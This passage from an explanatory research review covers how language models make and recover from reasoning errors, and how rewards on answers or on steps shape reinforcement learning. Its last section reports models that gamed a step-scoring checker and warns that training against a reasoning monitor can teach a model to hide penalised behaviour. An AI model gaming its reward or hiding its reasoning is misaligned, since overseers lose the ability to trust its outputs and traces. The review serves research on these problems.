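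Review lowered accuracy overall. Even when the researchers requested it only for answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

The researchers tested patching on problems that the model sometimes solved. They blended hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt, and the output became incoherent. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal an error, but changing it doesn't correct the error.

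Unlike the other patching results, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy, from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems. If the sample was that small, the model solved only two more problems, which is weak evidence for or against the paper's conclusion.

### Finding the step where recovery ends

A probe may be able to predict that an answer will be wrong but not locate the mistake. Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to sort wrong traces into three groups: those on problems the model could not solve from the start, those where it could still have recovered at every point tested, and those where one step ended the chance of recovery. They treated recovery as lost once the estimated chance of success fell to 10% or less and stayed there.

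The probe performed worst on traces with one ruinous step, where locating the error would be most useful. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it wrongly rated 81% of these traces as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the traces that the model could still have rescued.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict the position of the ruinous step and compared it with a rule that ignores hidden states and always picks the point the same fraction of the way through the trace. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of several probes did beat it in one of two configurations, so the states may contain some information about position. A better probe might still succeed, because the rollout labels are noisy and, for about half of the traces, the state used to represent the final step came from an earlier step.

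Half of the ruinous steps came after about 70% of the way through the trace in the smaller model and 75% in the larger one. This need not conflict with the early failure onsets that Zhu and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different events. A model can make its first mistake early and lose its chance to fix it much later.

### States that recover the answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had more success with patching. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each question twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They took the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning trace, inserted it at the end of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. Across 25 tasks, 17% of the states from Llama's traces and 28% of those from Qwen's produced the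 right answer. Some of these successful states came from traces that had ended in a wrong answer.

An earlier paper, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), found at least one hidden state that led to the right answer for over 99% of GSM8K questions. But the researchers tried nearly every token at about half of the layers, which gave them thousands of chances per question. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 21% of the replacements still led to the right answer.

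A successful state also does not have to contain the solution. States from early in the trace worked best, and they often made the model write out new steps even though it was told to give only an answer, which looks more like a fresh attempt than a hidden answer. In one question, Imma feeds each of her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model has to find how long 720 grams will last. The original trace counted only one cat and answered 6 days. A state from the word "need", near the start of the trace, made the model solve the problem again with all three cats and answer 2 days.

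In the November study, Mehrafarin and Konstas also combined the states for each question by averaging those that produced the right answer and subtracting half the average of those that did not. They then turned the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in the direction of the result before the model wrote anything.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
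| Written steps | 69% | 77% |
| Direction built for each question | 85% | 86% |
| One direction for each task | 46% | 50% |
| Average of the question's unsuccessful states | 9% | 16% |

The result in the third row is impressive, and the model used an average of only 19 tokens per question. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which states counted as successful. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, the successful states are the ones that lead the model to output "yes", so their average may encode little more than that word. The last row supports this reading, because averaging the unsuccessful states pushed accuracy far below that of the ordinary prompt.

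Arithmetic is harder to explain this way because the model still wrote short calculations before answering. Using an average direction for a whole task did not help, and neither did a first attempt to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone. The study shows that a state leading to the right answer usually exists, but not that the model can reach it unaided.

### Competition on longer problems

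Other researchers have searched smaller parts of the model for the cause of errors. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that require more steps of a familiar procedure than models were likely trained on, such as multiplying longer numbers.

The additional errors occurred mostly at a few kinds of token. In a parity puzzle with 50 actions, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. As the puzzles grew longer, these recall errors became much more common, while other kinds changed little. This is evidence against the assumption, used in the simplest compounding formula, that every token is equally likely to be wrong.

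The researchers compared right and wrong predictions at these tokens, focusing on attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer. When the model chose the wrong name, two of the later-layer heads that write the answer also contained the right name. On average, the wrong name ranked between second and third among these heads' candidate tokens, and the right name ranked between fourth and fifth.

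Heads in earlier layers determined which candidate the model predicted. Apart from a few basic heads that every prediction needed, almost entirely different heads supported right and wrong predictions. Switching off any one of four harmful heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 60 percentage points. According to Li and colleagues, the model often performs the right computation, but a competing one overrides it.

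They turned this into a correction method. When the model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold, a small language model picks three heads that are likely to be causing errors. The method switches them off one at a time and takes a majority vote over the resulting tokens. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Model | Original | Corrected | Corrected with known error locations |
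|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Part of the gain might come simply from rejecting the model's first choice at an uncertain point. The researchers tested this by removing Qwen2.5-7B's preferred token and sampling another. That helped slightly on the parity puzzle but did much worse on multiplication and a coding task, so the choice of head matters. The last column shows that much of the remaining difficulty is in finding the error. Switching off a head also can't supply a missing skill, and Llama 3 solved none of the multiplication problems under any of the three conditions.

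### Why the interventions need not conflict

These studies changed different things under different conditions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether changing hidden states can repair reasoning. One difference is how specific the changes were. Yuan and colleagues gained little from applying one direction to all problems, and Mehrafarin and Konstas gained nothing from applying one direction per task. The successful changes depended on the question, the step or the token.

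The steering experiment by Yuan and colleagues may also have used the wrong direction. They took a probe's weights as the error direction, but the weights that best separate two groups of states are not the same as the difference between the groups. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that these two directions were only weakly similar in their own probes (0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means identical). Their probes predicted something other than errors, but the same problem could affect the steering experiment.

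The two patching experiments also differed in their setup. Yuan and colleagues blended in states from another trace, which may have followed a different method with different intermediate numbers. Mehrafarin and Konstas inserted one state before the model had written anything, so there was no earlier text for the state to conflict with.

Many of the successes also relied on information that a deployed system would not have. The researchers at Meta knew which operation was premature, and Mehrafarin and Konstas used the right answers. Li and colleagues' method is an exception because it needed labeled errors only for training. Its gains were smaller, but it also improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two tasks not included in the training. The title of Yuan and colleagues' study, which calls the signal diagnostic and not causal, is therefore too general. Their experiments show that four uses of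 one kind of probe did not work.

### Is the reasoning in the text?

If a model's hidden states sometimes contain a correct answer that its written steps lack, those steps may not be the best place to study its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that a model reasons mainly through a sequence of hidden states and that its written steps show only part of that reasoning.

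Wang's argument draws on three kinds of evidence. A model's written reasoning often omits or misstates what determined its answer. Hidden states can contain an intermediate result, such as a bridge entity, before the model writes it or even if it never does. In some experiments, changing a few internal features improved reasoning without prompting the model to write out steps. Wang gives such interventions more weight than results from probes alone.

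The strongest reply is that on some tasks the written steps are part of the computation, as when a model writes down a bridge entity and uses it in a later step. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's baseline tests, Llama 3.1 8B solved almost none of the multistep arithmetic problems when it had to answer immediately, but 66% when it wrote out the steps. Qwen2.5-7B went from 2% to 89%. On movie recommendations, where no step depends on an earlier one, writing out the reasoning lowered both models' accuracy.

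Writing out the steps may instead help only because it gives the model more computation. Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. Planted errors can help separate the two explanations, because changing 168 to 158 alters the text's content but barely changes its length. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the content mattered a great deal for Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems but not for Gemma 2 9B on logic puzzles.

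Wang accepts that the text can be essential on some tasks and presents the hidden-state view as a default that further experiments could overturn. Evidence against it would include a finding that changing the text affects answers more than changing the hidden states when the amount of computation is held equal. For oversight, the choice of default matters less than whether a task needs written steps. Wang notes that a trace is more useful for detecting harmful behavior when that behavior requires complex step-by-step computation, because the model then can't act first and write a harmless explanation afterwards.

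## Reinforcement learning: rewarding the answer or the steps

Reinforcement learning changes the model, whereas finding an error in a finished trace doesn't by itself improve the model's next trace. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can base the score on the answer or on the individual steps.

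Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each problem, the model writes a group of traces, and each trace gets a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trace's advantage compares its reward with those of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token more likely in traces with a positive advantage and less likely in traces with a negative one.

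### One reward for five steps

Suppose a model solves the bakery problem in five steps by splitting 14 × 12 into 14 × 10 and 14 × 2. It writes a group of four traces:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | total is 14 × 12 | total is 14 × 12 | total is 14 × 12 | total is 14 × 12 |
| 2 | 14 × 10 = 140 | 14 × 10 = 140 | 14 × 10 = 140 | 14 × 10 = 140 |
| 3 | 14 × 2 = 28 | 14 × 2 = 28 | 14 × 2 = 28 | 14 × 2 = 24 |
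| 4 | 140 + 28 = 168 | 140 + 28 = 158 | 140 + 28 = 158 | 140 + 24 = 164 |
| 5 | 168 ÷ 8 = 21 | 158 ÷ 8 = 19.75 | 158 ÷ 8 = 21 | 164 ÷ 8 = 20.5 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage of every step | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Training makes all five of trace B's equations and statements less likely, even though four of them are true. It also makes the false sum and false division in trace C more likely. Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps deserve the reward.

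With enough traces, much of this noise cancels out. Steps 1 and 2 are the same in all four traces, so the changes to their probabilities add up to zero. The correct 14 × 2 = 28 appears in two successful traces and one failed one, so it becomes more likely overall, while 14 × 2 = 24 becomes less likely. The changes for the false sum 158 also cancel out here, but lucky traces like C are rare on such an easy problem, so over a larger sample it would become less likely.

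An answer reward gives the wrong credit to more steps when traces are long. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first errors in failed traces by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. More than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. In each of those traces, an answer reward would penalise at least 50 steps that came before the mistake.

On hard problems, rewarding the answer may give no training signal, because if every trace in a group fails, every advantage is zero. With a 5% chance of success per trace and eight traces, this happens 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got no reward on 45.6% of its MATH problems and 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

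### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

Step rewards look like the obvious remedy, and the results with PRM800K had encouraged researchers to try them. DeepSeek did so while developing R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
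- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit the PRM. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek considered process reward models (PRMs) useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It published no figures for its PRM experiments, so outsiders can't tell how strong its PRMs were.

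The success of rewarding answers influenced researchers more than these arguments did. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to recheck its work without any examples of rechecking. After that, researchers usually started with a reward for the answer and had to show that adding information about the steps helped.

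### Does learning from answers need more data?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites R1 as one sign that process supervision may matter less than people had thought. It proves that, under a certain assumption about the data, learning from only the total reward is not much harder than learning from a reward for each step.

In their setting, each of a trace's H steps has a true reward, but the learner sees only the sum. It fits step rewards that add up to the known total for each trace in a fixed dataset, then gives these to any algorithm that needs step rewards. The theorem limits the error this causes for a new policy, meaning a new rule for choosing steps. The difference between the policy's predicted and true average total reward is, up to a constant, at most

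H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of traces, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often that step occurs in that situation in the dataset.

C compares single steps rather than whole traces. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the data contain both options equally often, and the new policy picks one of them 90% of the time. The ratio of the policy's probability to the data's is 1.8 for that option at each step, but 1.8^20, or about 127,000, for the policy's most likely trace. A simpler analysis would depend on the whole-trace ratio.

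If many traces pass through the same situation, the fit can work even though errors can cancel, with one step's reward too high and another's too low. The data then combine each beginning with many different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in others.

This argument applies poorly to ordinary language models. A model's situation is all the text so far, so two traces with different beginnings never reach the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of tokens, coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole traces, and the theorem's main benefit disappears. The guarantee also applies only to data collected in advance, while GRPO collects new traces as the model changes. Because of the factor H^(3/2), keeping the same guarantee for traces ten times as long requires a thousand times as many traces.

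The theorem also concerns only the total reward. If that total is 1 for a right answer, a policy that always reaches right answers through faulty steps is optimal. So we can't tell from the theorem whether rewarding right answers produces sound reasoning.

The same paper also shows that rewarding a step by the chance of success after it, estimated from rollouts, can favour the wrong policy. Rewarding the change in that chance avoids this problem. In the eight-step solution used earlier to explain rollout labels, the chance of success fell from 75% to 37.5% at step 4. Rewarding the chance itself would give that step a reward of 0.375, while rewarding the change would give it a penalty of 0.375.

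### Replacing the first wrong step

InT, short for Intervention Training, uses the location of an error without training a PRM. It has five stages:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model compares its trace with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement, usually of under 200 tokens.
3. The researchers keep the replacement if at least one of 32 continuations from it reaches the right answer.
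4. The model learns to imitate the steps before the error followed by the replacement.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, with rewards for answers only.

Yang and colleagues tested the second stage on 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They sampled 32 new continuations from several starting points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average success |
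|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| The same steps and the error | 29 | 0.07% |
| The steps before the error and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The steps before the error and a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

Removing the error made almost no difference on these problems, because the model didn't know what to write instead. The reference solution supplied most of the missing knowledge. This limits the earlier finding that models recover better when someone removes the faulty text, because that finding came from problems the models could already solve some of the time.

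The model solved many fewer problems when the researchers trained it on the continuation as well as the replacement. With the replacement alone, it solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. The researchers suggest that copying a complete solution makes the model explore less during the reinforcement learning that follows.

The table shows the final results. The last column averages results on four sets of competition problems. In two of those sets, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right.

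| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Four-test average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.9% |

The paper highlights a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning alone accounts for about 12 of them. InT adds about two points on that test, which has only 40 problems, and about three on average. Training the model to imitate whole reference solutions made it worse. The researchers think this is because those solutions differ so much from the model's own writing, whereas an InT example is mostly the model's own text. They didn't compare InT with a PRM because no high-quality PRM was available for these models.

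### Restarting before the error

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs no reference solution. It builds on their earlier finding that models can often locate errors in reasoning they have written as separate thoughts.

For each problem, the model writes four traces from the beginning. It then identifies the first wrong thought in another trace that failed, restarts from just before that thought, and writes four continuations. The method compares the rewards of these continuations only with one another. Because they share the same opening, any difference in reward comes from what follows, so the update trains the model only on the new text. A control version restarts from a random thought.

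In the paper's theory, the benefit of a perfect locator depends on p, the chance that a random point in the model's traces is one where a better step would clearly help. The locator would multiply the number of samples needed by p² and the guaranteed improvement per update by 1/p. With p = 0.1, that means 100 times fewer samples and 10 times the improvement. These figures cover a single update and leave out the work of querying the locator.

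The researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three training runs:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Random restart | Restart before located error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| StrategyQA (everyday facts) | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
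| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

Restarting before the located error gave the best result on seven of the ten tests for Qwen and six for OLMo-3-7B. Oddly, neither GRPO nor restarts improved Qwen's results on olympiad problems, the kind it was training on, though the training did improve its common-sense results. The model may have learned something more general, such as how to present a final answer, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this. Qwen also got much of its gain from random restarts, so locating the error may account for only part of it. The physics scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs for both kinds of restart.

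On programming problems, located restarts reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or random restarts. The experiment used the same problems for training and evaluation, with different unit tests, so it measures how fast the model learned those problems.

Locating the error more accurately led to more successful continuations. About half the restarts began at or before the error that Claude Opus 4.5 identified. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the restart began later and kept some of the faulty text.

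The two methods seem to suit different problems. Restarts need a model that can sometimes find a better step, while InT can provide one if somebody has already written a solution.

### Step scores behind an answer check

Step scores can also provide a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. VeriGate, a version of GRPO, uses only the answers if some traces in the group succeed and others fail. If all of them fail, it scores their steps with a PRM. Each step's reward is then the sum of its own score and all later scores in that trace, and the method compares these sums across the group. A step therefore gets credit for good reasoning that follows from it.

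Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion one. These are averages of relative gains, which look large when the starting score is low. Average accuracy over the six tests rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Their results for the smaller model also allow a comparison of the parts:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
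| Answers only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward per trace | 10.0% |
| Separate step rewards | 21.7% |
| Multiplied step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate step rewards, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The switch matters more than how the method assigns step scores. Using step scores without an answer check did worse than GRPO, and far worse when the scores were multiplied. VeriGate beat the better of the two answer-only methods by just 1.2 points.

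The switch uses the PRM on the hardest problems, where the PRM's scores are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched whether answers were correct reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, where many correct traces scored low.

### Training a checker on answers alone

The credit problem may be less serious when the model being trained is a checker. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called TIPS for training one. The checker reasons in writing about a solution, labels each step and gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward depends only on that verdict, and it gets no feedback on whether its step labels are right.

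In one example, a solution to 0^(5^6431564) uses the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. The checker identifies 0 as the base, not the exponent, and rejects both the step and the answer. A checker that examines steps this way should reach the right verdict more often, so training should reinforce this behavior.

The researchers used 3,200 solutions with labels for the outcome only. The table shows scores before and after training for two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models:

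| Test | Instruct model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| First error in ProcessBench solutions (F1) | 63.8 → 77.7 | 60.3 → 85.2 |
| First error in agent runs (accuracy) | 42.5% → 45.0% | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| Right answer, best of 8 solutions | 71.6% → 72.8% | 72.8% → 73.3% |

The ProcessBench score of 85.2 is about the same as Claude Sonnet 5's, though the prompts differed. The thinking model became much better at locating errors but barely better at choosing answers, which again suggests that these are separate skills. The instruct model gained little from training unless it wrote out its reasoning. When it gave only labels, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

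Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory. If the verdict is hard to guess in advance, the checker usually gets it right, and the steps largely determine the verdict, then the written reasoning must contain information about the steps. The bound is fairly weak, because a checker could satisfy it by detecting that some step was wrong without identifying which one. The evidence that TIPS teaches a checker to locate errors comes from the experiments.

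The effect also depends on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at verdicts, but its step checking peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had found a shortcut. Gains were smaller on agent runs, where a task can fail because the agent left something out, so there is no wrong step to find. Answer labels would also teach a checker to accept flawed solutions with right answers, which were common among ProcessBench's hardest problems.

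### Proofs

Checking the final answer doesn't work when the task is to prove a statement, because the statement is given and the model has to produce the reasoning. The reward has to come from checking the proof itself.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks proofs. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find faults in proofs. Because a verifier can reject a bad proof for the wrong reason, a second check, called meta-verification, examines whether the reported faults are real. Training rewards the proof writer partly for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before submitting them. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to check, so DeepSeek uses more computation to label them automatically and trains the verifier further on those labels. The method rewards whole proofs, but the verifier has to find specific faults to judge them.

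*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a simpler reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems that awarded points for intermediate results and subtracted them for particular gaps. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the scheme to mark each proof from 0 to 7, and GRPO applied that single mark to the whole proof. Partial credit gives the model more information than a pass or fail, but it doesn't show which paragraph lost the points.

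Before this stage, the model learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept the wrong proofs because they might still teach the model how to write a proof. The scores below are percentages. The first two tests require proofs, and the third requires only answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
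| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Nearly all of QED-Nano's improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation, while reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench. Reinforcement learning also added 10 points on the answer-only test, even though it rewarded only proofs. QED-Nano needed about two million tokens per problem to match DeepSeekMath-V2.

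A team member with experience marking such proofs also compared several models' writing. The starting model's proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which the evaluator blamed on training that overemphasized final answers. This is one person's judgment of a sample, but it fits the concern that rewarding final answers teaches a model to reach results it can't justify.

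### Steps that please the checker

The main risk of rewarding steps is that the model learns to write whatever the checker scores highly. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, for instance, a model solving the bakery problem could keep repeating that there are 8 bags. Each repetition is true and could score well, but it doesn't help solve the problem.

Agrawal and colleagues observed this kind of exploitation when they used multiplied step scores as the reward. The PRM's scores rose quickly during training while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. The model's responses looked orderly, with numbered steps and recurring stock phrases, but contained basic errors. The researchers then scored the responses with a second PRM that had played no part in the training:

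| Reward in training | Score from training PRM | Score from second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first model scored higher than the second on the PRM it had trained against and lower on the other PRM, while both models almost always failed. This is good evidence that the first model had learned what its training PRM scores highly, but weaker evidence that VeriGate improved reasoning, because the second PRM, Math-Shepherd, is poor at finding errors.

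VeriGate's comparison within each group gives some protection against stylistic tricks that raise rewards. If a trick raises every summed reward in the group by the same amount, the advantages don't change. But a trick that adds a little to each step's score raises the sums more in longer traces, so the model could still gain by writing more steps.

Rahman and colleagues got better results by training a model on verdicts from their explanation-writing PRM than on known answers, but they needed strict format rules to keep the model from exploiting the PRM. More generally, training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning traces less informative, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour the monitor penalises rather than stop it.

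The most direct test for exploitation is to have people read the output. The evaluator of QED-Nano's proofs looked for signs that the model was gaming its automatic grader and found no clear evidence. The evaluator and the grader agreed on most problems, although the grader sometimes gave slightly higher marks. They differed substantially on only one problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the evaluator rejected the model's long calculation for an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues doubt that this was exploitation, since other models had tried similar calculations on the same problem. The grader in this comparison was Gemini 3 Pro, which marked the final tests, not the smaller model that had supplied the rewards.
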